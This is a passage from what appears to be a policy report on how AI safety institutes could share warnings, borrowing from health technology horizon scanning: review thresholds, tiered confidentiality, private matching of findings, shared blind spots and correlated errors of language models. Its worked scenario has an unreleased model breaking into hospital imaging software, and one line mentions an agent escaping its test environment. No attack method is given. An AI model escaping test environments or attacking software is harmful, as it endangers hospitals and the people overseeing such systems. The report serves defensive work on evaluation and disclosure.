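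Recording a disagreement does not get the signal tested, though, so any one member should be able to force a review. In a Danish study that Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues cite, experts failed to predict three of the eight cancer drugs that went on to affect the health system. If only one person on a panel notices an important signal, a majority rule will usually exclude it.

The cost is more false alarms. Suppose that a panel gets 200 signals a month and ten of them are important. Each member has a 40 percent chance of giving an important signal the top rating, and a 5 percent chance of giving it to an unimportant one. If the members judge independently, the rules compare like this:

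| Top ratings needed for a review | Important signals reviewed (of 10) | Unimportant signals reviewed (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 43 |
| Two | 7 | 4 |
| Three | 3 | Almost none |

With these invented figures, lowering the threshold from a majority to two members is clearly worthwhile. Lowering it to one finds two or three more important signals a month but adds about 40 reviews. If a review takes half a day, that is roughly the work of one full-time analyst. Real panels would gain less, because members with similar training tend to miss the same things.

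Whether the extra analyst is worth it depends on what the panel might miss. The English scanning centre made high sensitivity, which means flagging a large share of important developments, an explicit measure of its performance and accepted the larger workload. Two votes would be a reasonable requirement for a fifth blood pressure pill, but one should be enough for a signal that might involve many deaths or irreversible harm.

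A few limits would keep the workload down. Each member could have, say, four forced reviews a month, a maximum of 20 for the panel, which would encourage members to save them for what worries them most. The member should state in writing what result would change their mind. The review should be a light test of the kind INESIA recommends, with no alert to ministers unless it finds something. A false alarm then takes up only half a day of an evaluator's time.

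## Sharing findings without leaking them

Once an institute has ranked a signal, it has to decide who else may see it. British health authorities ask drug companies for confidential data and show it to very few people, while IHSI works only from public sources. AI institutes will probably need both approaches, because some of their findings concern models that anyone can download and others concern models that a developer has shown them in confidence.

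### Taking company secrets or refusing them

UK PharmaScan is the database of future medicines that companies fill in themselves. The health ministry and the industry's trade association created it under a 2009 agreement on drug prices, and Vogler reports that it has operated since 2010. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Introducing new medicines in the NHS in the UK* (2025), companies start entering data three years before a medicine becomes available in the UK, or at the start of phase III trials if that is earlier. Each record covers the medicine and its intended use, the trials, the company's regulatory plans and the likely cost to the health service. The database notifies its users when a company updates a record.

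UK PharmaScan lets only the manufacturer, the national health service bodies and the horizon scanning organisations read these records, and all of them have signed user agreements with confidentiality clauses. The ministry's more recent account also mentions NICE and the medicines regulator as users. Companies pay nothing and fill in one record instead of answering each agency separately.

They have other reasons to take part. Under the Department of Health and Social Care's *2024 voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing access and growth*, member companies promise to keep complete records on all the medicines they are developing, and aim to create each record at least three years before the expected authorisation. A company that materially fails to meet the scheme's requirements can lose its place in it. NICE's *Patients to receive medicines 3 to 6 months faster* describes another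 incentive, a joint service that coordinates a medicine's licensing with its appraisal. Companies that want to use it should register on PharmaScan three years ahead.

The database still has gaps. *Highlights from the UK's December 2025 VPAG metrics* (Barham, 2026) quotes official figures showing nearly 10 percent more records in December 2025 than in April 2024, but this growth doesn't show how many medicines are missing. Khan and colleagues report that the English analysts check PharmaScan "where a record exists", and that companies outside the UK and the EU can find it hard to engage. Some companies aren't asked to use the database until they contact NICE about an appraisal, which may delay it.

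IHSI turned down a similar arrangement. Researchers had suggested letting companies enter and update their own data, which would save IHSI work and make its records more complete. Its board replied that IHSI had deliberately stayed independent of companies and relied on public data to avoid confidentiality problems.

The British mostly gain detail from company data, such as when the company plans to apply for approval and what it expects the medicine to cost. They gain less time than one might expect, because trial registers list many medicines in phase II, before their makers have to create a PharmaScan record. Cost was among the three facts that IHSI's members most wanted in their database, along with the intended use and the number of patients. Companies rarely publish a price years ahead, so IHSI has to estimate it or leave it blank. On the other hand, IHSI can treat companies that never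 answer emails the same as any others.

Independence is harder to judge. Companies decide what to put in PharmaScan and may have reasons to be optimistic about a launch date or vague about a price. Some of IHSI's sources are company announcements, which have the same weakness, but anyone can check them. IHSI's members also use its data to negotiate prices, so they can hardly expect the same companies to tell them everything. IHSI doesn't depend on companies' trust, while PharmaScan requires the companies that use it to trust every organisation with access.

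IHSI uses public sources but keeps its High Impact Reports confidential to members, probably because a manufacturer would bargain harder if it knew that five experts had given its medicine nearly the highest possible score. This confidentiality made it harder for researchers to measure how much governments used the reports, because they could not simply count references to them in other agencies' documents.

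AI institutes could keep two registers on this model. One would contain only what they learn from public releases, papers and their own tests of open-weight models, so no developer could object to the institutes sharing it. The other would contain what developers told them in confidence. If the institutes combined the two, the strictest contract would soon determine who could read the whole register. The first register would still need some protection, because attackers could use a list of which downloadable models are best at which attacks.

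### Who may read what in the health networks

EuroScan used neither extreme. Packer, in *EuroScan International Network*, divides access to the shared database like this:

| | Basic details | Full record, if public | Full record, if restricted | Adding technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone else | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A hospital planner in a country outside the network could learn from the basic details that a device was coming and which agency to ask about it, even without access to the rest.

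Agencies often used the restricted category. Packer counts 1,901 outputs from the English scanning centre in the five years to 2017, of which 1,068 (56 percent) were restricted. The centre presumably had to restrict many of these because they contained information from companies.

Other countries differ in how much they make public. According to Vogler, Norway publishes the medicines it identifies in an open database, while the Veneto region puts its data on a platform that only Italian regions can use. Sweden sends its full list of identified medicines to the scanning group and to representatives of the county councils, as *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* explains, but publishes its assessments of the most important ones on a public website. In Brazil some reports are internal to the health ministry, and reading them for *Horizon scanning in Brazil* required the ministry's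 formal authorisation.

The most detailed rules come from Wales, where a public centre called AWTTC advises the health service on medicines. *Use of pharmaceutical company data* (2026) limits access to AWTTC's scanning reports to a small number of named employees, who sign a confidentiality agreement every year. AWTTC can audit all access to confidential information. Each local health board may nominate only two people to use a separate tool that contains secret discount prices, and AWTTC can remove anyone it believes has misused the information. AWTTC refuses freedom-of-information requests for confidential material. If it breaches a company's confidence, it must tell the company as early as possible so that the company can limit the damage.

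AWTTC also has rules against too much secrecy, which AI institutes would need at least as much. Without them, a cautious lawyer would mark every page as confidential. A company may mark only particular items, such as individual figures, and not a whole submission or a complete section. A figure that has appeared anywhere, even in an abstract, is no longer confidential. A result that AWTTC calculates from confidential figures can be confidential only if a reader could use it to work out the original figures or if it would reveal other confidential information.

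There appears to be no public record of a leak from PharmaScan, EuroScan's restricted records or IHSI's reports. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agency that leaked a company's data would tell the company, and neither would gain from publicity. Refusals to share are easier to document. Besides the Welsh rule on information requests and IHSI's rejection of company data, NICE and Canada's drug agency both keep confidential the indicators they use to judge their own scanning.

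### Why AI findings are harder to share

A leaked PharmaScan record could cost a company money, but most of its contents lose their value to competitors once the medicine is on sale. A finding about an AI model may be a trade secret, a government secret and an information hazard at the same time. For example, an evaluator working in a classified US government setting might discover a way to make an unreleased model write dangerous software. The developer has a claim to the details of its model, the government controls the test result, and the technique would remain dangerous even if both agreed to publish it.

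The reasons for secrecy also end at different times. The developer may stop caring about some details once it releases the model, while officials may keep the result classified for years. The hazard lasts until somebody fixes the weakness, which may never happen if the model's weights are public. A single "confidential" stamp with one expiry date would therefore be wrong for at least part of the record.

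A finding can still be dangerous after its technical details are removed. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaked evaluation results could steer malicious or competing groups towards research they would not otherwise have considered promising. An estimate of how easily people could misuse a model might also give someone a reason to try to steal access to it. An attacker who hears that a method exists can look for one without worrying that there is nothing to find. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms.

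Thurnherr suggests that before sharing useful information, institutes ask whether it may be proprietary and whether leaking it could advance capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information with the whole AI Network by default. If either answer is yes, the institute doesn't share it with the network, but may still tell a trusted ally. The institute decides less certain cases individually.

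The information that passes easily, such as evaluation standards, largely matches what Adan and colleagues considered low-risk. Detailed testing methods, forecasts and the results of tests on released models are in the uncertain group. Results from unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies and proprietary model information stay out of the network. Thurnherr's groupings are reasonable, but they would keep the earliest warnings from most members, because an institute usually gets its earliest strong evidence by testing a model before release.

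The sorting also treats each kind of information as a single unit. Thurnherr accepts that institutes might share less detailed versions of incident reports, and that the categories need finer divisions. Institutes can also share only part of a test result. Saying "we have found something serious about cyber-attacks" is much less risky than sharing the prompts that produced the result.

### The Canadian case for openness

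At their San Diego talks, the AI Network's members left open the question of what evaluators should share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the institute dates to 8 July 2026, offers one answer. UK AISI describes it as "a case for maximum transparency", although a good part of it is about what to withhold.

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state the evaluation's purpose and method, the model version and settings they tested, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflicts of interest. If an institute announces only that a model scored 83 percent on 100 questions, readers cannot tell whether it is really worse than one that scored 87. If the institute also gives the range of likely scores, which is 74 to 89 percent for the first model in the Canadian example, readers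 can see that it may not be.

Evaluators should hold back three kinds of material. Some test questions themselves contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Records of successful jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards) would give attackers instructions. And if a developer trains its next model on published test questions, good answers to them no longer show what the model can do. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to prevent this.

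Instead of sharing dangerous questions, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps invent harmless examples. This is the most useful part of the Canadian advice for a warning network because it lets other institutes judge the quality of a test they may not see. Sharing with developers is harder, because they need to know about vulnerabilities but might also train on the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that model owners and outside evaluators both need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

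The Canadian institute also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers or owners. It mentions the AI Network's members as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods sent over a secure channel. Thurnherr is warier of this, since detailed ways to elicit dangerous capabilities are in the uncertain group. The Canadian institute also wants each decision to follow an analysis of what readers could infer, which narrows the disagreement. But it treats ten governments as one trusted audience, which may be too broad for sharing the most dangerous findings.

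### A record in four tiers

Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of the same record. EuroScan had two tiers, basic details and the full entry. An AI record needs more tiers, because the step from disclosing that something exists to explaining how to do it is too large.

| Tier | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence and domain | The broad subject, the date and a contact | Staff at all ten member institutes |
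| 2. Severity and confidence | Scores, likely date of wide availability, what to do now | Two named people at each institute |
| 3. Evidence summary | The model, test conditions, success rate and limitations | Named people who need it to act or to test |
| 4. Full method | Prompts, tools, logs and test questions | Individuals the originator approves one by one |

The institute that made the finding should write tier 1 so that it would do little harm if a newspaper printed it. An entry like "Cyber, March 2027, ask this person" is enough for another institute with a similar worry to get in touch. The domain, here "Cyber", should come from a short list of broad terms, because a precise label can give away the finding.

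Tier 2 uses the scores from the ranking form and adds one compulsory field, an action readers can take without further information. This field will often be hard to write, but without it a minister would learn only that something bad might happen.

Tier 3 gives another institute enough information to judge the quality of the evidence. It follows the Canadian minimum, including the range of uncertainty, but leaves out the technique. This is enough for most decisions about whether to repeat a test or spend money on defences. Tier 4 is for the few people who will repeat the test or fix the problem.

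Every additional reader is another possible leak. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking a record in a year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 2 percent with two readers, 18 percent with 20, and 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is invented and real leaks are not independent, but the calculation explains why the Welsh centre names two people at each health board.

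Each record also needs the following controls:

- **Originator control.** The body that supplied the information decides who else may receive it. The Welsh rules come close to this, since the company has the final decision on making its data public, and a reader may not pass scanning data to a third party without AWTTC's consent.
- **A named contact.** One person answers questions and requests for a higher tier, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
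- **An expiry date.** On that date the originator has to renew the restrictions, relax them or withdraw the record. If nobody does anything, tier 3 opens to all members, while tier 4 stays closed.
- **An access log.** The log shows who opened which tier and when. After a leak, it tells investigators where to start.

Originator control makes governments willing to contribute, but it can also stop a warning from reaching the people in danger. An institute might refuse permission because it wants to protect a national company, or its contact might be asleep. The originator should decide in advance what readers may do with each tier. For instance, readers of tier 2 could always pass the recommended action to hospitals or power companies in their own country without explaining the reason. The originator should also have to answer a request for tier 3 within 24 hours and give a written reason if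 it refuses.

The institute that originates a finding is often not the only party with a say over sharing it. If the finding came from testing an unreleased model, the institute's contract may also give the developer a say. Asking the developer's lawyers each time would take too long, so institutes should get permission to share tiers 1 and 2 when they sign the testing agreement. A developer may accept this more readily than a general right to share, because these tiers need not mention the developer.

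### From first report to public notice

Suppose Singapore's institute tests an unreleased closed model early in 2027. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a program that many hospitals use to store X-ray images. It succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, using a sequence of prompts that an evaluator devised. The model, the program and the figures are hypothetical.

On 1 March, the institute records the finding:

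| Tier | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber. Recorded 1 March 2027. Contact: the network's duty officer. Expires 31 March. |
| 2 | Severity 3 of 3, strength of evidence 1 of 3. Open-weight models may be able to do this in four to seven months. Action: list all medical software that is reachable from the internet, and have staff ready to install updates within two days. |
| 3 | An unreleased closed model broke into a common hospital imaging program in 6 of 20 attempts (30 percent; likely range 15 to 52 percent), with safeguards off and no human help. One team, one simulated hospital. |
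| 4 | The program's name and version, the flaw, the prompts, the attack code and the complete logs. |

The contact in tier 1 is a duty officer at the network, so the entry does not identify Singapore. If people in the industry knew that Singapore had an agreement with only one developer, Singapore's name and the date might reveal whose model was involved. This is the Welsh problem of working backwards from a published result to a secret figure. Before an entry is posted, someone who did not write it should spend ten minutes trying to guess the contents of each tier from the one below it.

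The institute also telephones the company that makes the imaging program and gives it the details of the flaw. The company is outside the network, but nobody else can fix the program. The company does not need the prompts or the name of the model, but the model's developer needs the prompts, which it can use to improve its safeguards.

By 3 March, two people at each of the other nine institutes have read tier 2. Kenya's institute asks its health ministry to make the list of software. The British institute asks for tiers 3 and 4 so that it can repeat the test. Singapore approves two evaluators by name, and the developer agrees to give them access to the model. The evaluators succeed in 8 of 20 attempts. Singapore raises the evidence score to 2, but not to 3, because the British team used the same prompts and so did not find the weakness independently.

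The imaging company releases a fix on 22 March, and Singapore opens tier 3 to all members. Hospitals get a month to install the fix, and on 22 April the institutes publish a short notice with the name of the program, the date of the fix and the success rate. The prompts stay in tier 4 because they may work against other software. The contact renews that restriction for six months and makes a note to try the prompts on the next major open-weight model.

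The imaging company might take six months to fix the program, and by then an open-weight model might have the same capability. Singapore would then have to decide whether to name the program before a fix exists, so that hospitals could disconnect it. The tiers do not make that decision easier, but the hospitals would at least have their lists ready.

### Comparing secrets without revealing them

For a few findings, even sharing at tier 1 may reveal too much. If an institute has only ever worried about one thing in a domain, its colleagues can roughly infer what it has found from a new entry there. Yet two institutes with the same finding would benefit from knowing that they both have it, because they could pool their evidence and warn the developer together.

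The institutes in Ottawa and Tokyo might compare hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can calculate the text from the string. If each institute hashed a description of its finding and the strings were identical, they would know the findings matched.

This fails if the possible descriptions are few enough to guess. Suppose the network describes each finding by choosing from 30 models, 40 capabilities and 60 types of target, which makes 72,000 possible descriptions. An ordinary computer can hash a million short texts in a second, so an analyst in Tokyo could hash all 72,000 in less than a tenth of a second and see which one matched Ottawa's string. Adding a secret password to every description before hashing would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the other institutes, which have to know the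 password to take part.

Free text would be harder to guess, but the hashes would hardly ever match. "Model breaks into hospital imaging software" and "Model attacks X-ray storage program" may describe the same event, yet their hashes would be completely different. Even an extra comma changes the whole hash. Health agencies have an easier task because a medicine has a generic name, or at least a company code, that everybody copies. AI institutes would have to agree on fixed terms, as EuroScan's members did, but fixed terms make plain hashes easy to guess.

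Private set intersection solves the guessing problem. It lets two parties find out which items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

1. Both institutes turn each description into a number by the same public rule.
2. Ottawa chooses a secret number and raises its description number to that power. It divides the result by a prime number that both have agreed on and keeps only the remainder. Tokyo does the same with a secret of its own.
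3. They exchange the remainders. Each raises the number it has received to its own secret power and again keeps the remainder.
4. They compare the results. If the descriptions were the same, so are the final numbers, because it makes no difference in which order the two powers are applied.

With small numbers, anyone can check this by hand. Suppose the prime is 23, Ottawa's secret is 4, Tokyo's secret is 7, and both have a finding with the number 3. Ottawa calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. Tokyo calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2. After the exchange, Tokyo raises 12 to the seventh power and Ottawa raises 2 to the fourth, and both get a remainder of 16. If Tokyo's finding had been number 4, it would have sent 8, and Ottawa would have ended up with 2, which does not match Tokyo's 16.

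Tokyo cannot test its guesses as it could with plain hashes. To find out whether the 12 it received stands for finding 3, it would have to raise 3 to Ottawa's secret power. It could try every power with a prime as small as 23, so real systems use primes with hundreds of digits or an equivalent method. A network building such a system now should choose a version that can withstand quantum computers, since someone could record the exchange today and break it years later.

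The mathematics does not stop a participant from lying about what it has found. If Tokyo entered all 72,000 descriptions as its own, it would learn everything on Ottawa's list. The network should limit each institute to, say, ten entries a round, and require it to show a dated record of the finding after a match. Ten random guesses would have a 1 in 7,200 chance of matching a particular finding. But if Tokyo already suspected which model was involved, only 2,400 descriptions would be left, and the chance would rise to 1 in 240.

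Two evaluators may choose different fixed terms for the target of the same attack, such as "hospitals" and "databases", and so miss the match. Comparing only the model and the capability would avoid this but produce some false matches, which the two contacts could clear up by telephone. It would also let a participant that knew the model cover a quarter of the 40 capabilities with ten guesses. No choice of terms prevents both missed matches and guessing, so an institute should never read "no match" as proof that its partner has found nothing.

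This is a complicated system for ten institutes that have perhaps a few dozen such findings between them. A neutral official trusted by every member could compare the entries by hand and would notice when two differently worded entries described the same finding. Private matching is worth building only for findings that members would refuse to show even to that official. Classified results are the obvious candidates, though a government might well consider even the existence of a match classified.

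### What small members would get

One objection is that tiers formalise inequality between institutes. The British and American institutes would see each other's full methods, while Kenya's would get only vague descriptions of concerns. Thurnherr's framework tends this way, since under it the most sensitive findings go only to trusted allies, if they are shared at all. A small institute might reasonably ask why it should contribute its own findings in return for entries that give only a topic, such as cyber, and a person to contact.

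The objection is weaker than it sounds for much defensive work. In the hypothetical hospital case, Kenya's health ministry needed to know which software to look for and how fast to install updates, and the prompts would not have helped it. A hospital short of staff may even gain more from the three weeks' notice than a rich one with its own security team.

Tier 2 is less adequate when a government has to spend money or take a political risk. A minister who wants to take a service offline will ask how anyone knows the danger is real, and a score of 3 from two foreign colleagues is a poor answer. Small institutes also learn how to test models partly by seeing how others do it, so years of reading only summaries would leave them dependent on the large ones. For some dangers, such as a closed model that could help an expert alter a virus, most countries may be unable to do anything, however much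 they know.

Giving access according to a person's job, as the Welsh rules do, might reduce the inequality. Every Welsh health board, whatever its size, can have two people read the secret prices, because every board buys medicines. The AI Network could likewise give tier 3 access to any member whose country uses the affected software or whose language the problem appears in. It could also lend staff between institutes, so that an evaluator from Nairobi could spend six months at the British institute and work on tier 4 material there without the files leaving London.

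The network can test the objection with its own records. Every six months, the members with the least access could review the entries they had received and mark the ones they had been able to act on. If the marked share stayed low, say below a third, the large institutes would be restricting too much or writing poor instructions, and the network could check the access log to see which of them had refused most requests for more information.

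## Preventing shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a development that several institutes miss for the same reason. Sharing findings can create one, because an analyst who can see nine other institutes' lists will naturally start with them and may miss whatever the nine missed. In the medical networks, a common database and a common contractor could easily have produced shared blind spots.

### The database that members searched

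In 2008, EuroScan's members rated internet sources for relevance and gave their own database the best scores. On a scale where 1 is most relevant, its median score was 1 for drugs, devices and diagnostics, and 2 for procedures and health programmes. Between 8 and 11 of the 13 responding agencies scored it, depending on the type of technology. Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues had expected the database to score well because another scanning system had already prioritised everything in it.

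That makes the database convenient for a busy analyst, but it also lets one agency's selection shape the next one's. Suppose the Danish agency leaves out a new surgical stapler because Danish surgeons rarely do the operation it is used for. An agency in a country where the operation is common will not find the stapler in the database and might conclude that it doesn't matter. Some of the other highly rated sources had the same drawback because they were also scanning or assessment agencies, such as those of Canada and England.

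The members were also mostly reading about technologies that a few agencies had chosen. *Differences in the identification process for new and emerging health technologies*, by Ibargoyen-Roteta, Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues (2009), found that four agencies made 81 percent of the entries, and that some agencies concentrated on drugs and others on devices. If an agency that specialised in devices lost staff, its colleagues abroad would have learned about fewer devices, even if their own work stayed the same. Agencies also entered devices at a later stage than drugs, so anyone who waited for a device to appear in the database learned about it late.

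The damage may have been small, because more than half of the EuroScan systems also searched primary sources, and agencies' website lists hardly overlapped when researchers compared them in 2002. To measure the damage, researchers would have to identify technologies that later proved important but were missing from the database, then check whether the agencies that relied on it most had missed them most often. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

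### One contractor for several systems

ECRI worked for AHRQ from 2010 to 2015, for PCORI from late 2018 and for IHSI from 2021, so never for all three at once. When it announced the IHSI contract, ECRI (2021) cited its work for both American bodies as a qualification. AHRQ's system also had a broader scope, covering everything from drugs to care programmes, while IHSI's database covers only medicines that may reach the European market within two and a half years.

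Hiring an experienced contractor probably saved IHSI several years of trial and error, but a contractor's habits can easily pass from one contract to the next. If ECRI's staff undervalue a source, an American research funder and nine European governments may miss the same medicine. ECRI also has a network of more than 300 medical and scientific experts, and its staff might naturally ask the same cancer specialist about the same drug for both contracts.

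IHSI has some protection against this. A committee approves the procedures for every data field, and IHSI says these build on the practice of its members' national agencies. People outside ECRI can therefore object to a bad source, but it is harder for them to notice that a good one is missing.

Separate contractors would still share many sources. In a sample of agencies' reports on new non-drug technologies, almost half of the references were to grey literature (material outside the scientific journals). Manufacturers, the American trial register and the American regulator accounted for almost half of those references. If a company delays its announcement, all the contractors will find out late.

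Nobody has published a measurement of any harm from the concentration of contracts either. IHSI could make one with fairly little effort, because England's scanning centre does not belong to IHSI and makes its own list of medicines. IHSI could compare the two lists for a past year and see which medicines only the English centre had found.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose five institutes each miss 30 percent of important signals. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given signal is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

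Now suppose that all five institutes miss the same fifth of signals for a shared reason, such as a source that none of them reads. Each also misses one in eight of the remaining signals, so it still misses 30 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Anyone who checked the institutes one at a time would find no change in their performance, but the chance that all five miss a signal is now about 20 percent.

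| | Independent misses | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One institute misses a signal | 30% | 30% |
| All five miss it | 0.2% | 20% |
| All ten miss it, if five more join | Less than 0.001% | 20% |
| Signals that all five miss, if 50 important ones appear each year | One every eight years | Ten a year |

The institutes have to remove the common cause of their missed signals, or at least free one institute from it. Adding institutes or working harder does not affect that cause. Even if every institute found every signal the cause left visible, all of them would still miss the 20 percent of signals it hides.

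The example is deliberately extreme, because real institutes share some causes with some colleagues and few with all of them. Their figure probably lies between 0.2 and 20 percent. A network that doesn't know where in that range it falls can't justifiably reassure ministers by telling them that ten institutes have looked and found nothing.

### Estimating what nobody found

AI safety institutes could use capture–recapture with their lists of signals, as epidemiologists do with overlapping lists of patients. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and then catch a second lot. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the higher the estimate.

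Suppose institute A lists 40 signals from January and institute B lists 30, with 20 signals on both lists. B has found half of A's signals. If B is just as good at finding the signals that A missed, its 30 signals are half of all there were to find, and the total is 60. Together the two institutes have listed 50 different signals, so about 10 remain unseen. With lists this short the estimate is rough, and its 95 percent range runs from about 50 to 70, so the institutes may have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

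Copying makes the result look better than it is. If B took 8 of the 20 common signals from A's list, those 8 don't show how well B searches. Without them, B has 22 signals, 12 of them also on A's list, and the estimated total rises to about 73.

| | A's own finds | B's own finds | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
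| B copied 8 from A | 40 | 22 | 12 | 73 | 23 |
| A copied 8 from B | 32 | 30 | 12 | 80 | 30 |

In all three cases the institutes have the same 50 signals in front of them. A network that ignored the copying would think it had missed 10 signals when the better estimate is 23 or even 30. The direction of copying matters too, so a record should include who passed the signal to whom. (The higher estimates assume that the copying institute would never have found the eight signals by itself. If B would have found three of them, the total is about 67.)

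Health researchers have run into this problem when counting people who use drugs. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call people "precaptured" when they appear on two services' lists because one service referred them directly to the other, and warn that such referrals can seriously bias the standard models' estimates. A EuroScan member that copied an entry from the database into its own list created much the same kind of overlap for a medical device.

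*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which used the method to estimate how many patients at a French hospital had kidney damage from medicines, lists several other conditions for using it. Both sources must define a case the same way and cover the same period and place. Nobody may enter or leave the population during the count, and the researchers must recognise every case that appears on both lists. For AI signals, institutes should therefore compare their findings for one fixed month, and somebody has to decide whether "agent escapes its test environment" and "sandbox failure" are the same signal.

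The estimate also depends on all signals being about equally easy to find, which is never quite true. Every institute will list a major model release, while an obscure paper may appear on no list. The overlap between lists then consists mostly of easy-to-find signals, so the estimate is too low.

In the worst case, capture–recapture counts none of the signals that are hidden from every institute. In the common-cause example, 20 of the 100 important signals are hidden from everybody, and each institute finds 70 of the other 80. Any two lists would share about 61 signals, so capture–recapture would estimate a total of 80. The two institutes would conclude that they had missed about one signal between them, when they had actually missed 21. A large overlap is therefore reassuring only if the institutes searched in different places. A small overlap is easier to interpret, because it nearly always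 means there is more to find.

### Where AI institutes are already alike

Using the same test software is probably the easiest way for AI institutes to acquire the same blind spot. If a popular testing framework stops agents after a fixed number of steps by default, every institute that keeps the default will underestimate models that need more steps to succeed. A popular benchmark can cause a similar problem. ExploitBench, for example, covers flaws in one part of one browser. If all the institutes ranked models by it, they could miss a model that was mediocre at attacking browsers but unusually good at attacking hospital equipment.

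The institutes with early access to models also depend on the same few developers, mostly large American companies, and each company decides which version to hand over. If a company supplies a version without a tool that the public product will have, the British and American institutes may both test the weaker system and agree that it is safe. If a company has signed no agreement, its models may get no independent test before release.

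Common guidance can spread one institute's assumptions to the others. Although the AI Network's members agreed on their testing practices together, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the preliminary consensus as reflecting many of the American institute's own efforts, including its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. That draft may well be the best available, but if it omits something, up to ten institutes could now overlook it too.

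Two of the agreed practices illustrate the risk: fixing an evaluation's purpose beforehand and, as UK AISI also reports, using report templates to make evaluations repeatable. Both improve ordinary tests, but evaluators who follow them closely may pay less attention to behaviour nobody thought to look for, and the template may have no place to report it. The members also recommended reading transcripts as a quality check, which could help evaluators notice such behaviour. They had not agreed on how flexible the templates should be.

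### When language models read the evidence

No institute can read every new paper on AI, so institutes will increasingly use language models to screen papers first. This could reproduce the EuroScan database problem on a larger scale, because institutes using models from different companies may still all discard the same paper.

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate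 models, even when they came from different companies. Institutes that each choose the best model available may therefore have the same blind spots.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which closely resembles the sorting of signals. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of this difference is harmless, because some applicants were unsuitable for the job. The other applicants without interviews are like a signal that all 20 institutes reject, each assuming that another would catch it.

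Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a group of models adds to a single one. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models were each wrong on about a third of the pairs, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

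9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

So the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, more than a hundred times as many as independent errors would have produced. That rate, about 5 percent, is still well below the 20 percent in the common-cause example. Unanimous answers were not very reassuring either, since 9 percent of them were wrong.

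The format of a task also affects how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and counted how often all of them failed on the same question. On a set of difficult science questions, this almost never happened when the models chose from a list of answers, but it did happen on some of the same questions when they had to write their own. Correlations between pairs of models understated these joint failures several times over. Reading a paper for signs of danger is more like writing an answer than choosing one, because the reader has no list of possible dangers to pick from.

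Choosing models from different families gives only limited protection against shared blind spots. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs among 15 open-weight models, using internal signals of whether a model treats a claim as true. With one method of reading these signals, pairing different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second method it rose slightly.

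Their formula explains why. The chance that two readers both make an error depends on how often each is wrong (*p*₁ and *p*₂) as well as on the correlation between their errors (*ρ*):

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each miss 30 percent of important papers and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss the same 16.6 percent of papers. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5 percent. But if the only model from another family misses 40 percent, the pair will miss 17.8 percent even at the lower correlation, which is worse than the first pair. An institute should therefore test a second model on old papers whose importance it already knows before adding it for variety.

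Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The user gives two models a claim and its opposite as separate questions, for example that one number is below another and that it is above it. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An institute could do the same with "this paper reports a new capability" and "this paper reports no new capability". The check is easy to run, but it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

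None of these experiments involved sorting signals about AI risk, where the correlations could be higher or lower. The results are also partly encouraging for a warning network, which doesn't need its readers to agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of them, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. An institute that uses several models should therefore keep any paper that one of them flags and let a person decide. It will have more to read, but a vote would discard most of the variety among the models.

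### Remedies and their costs

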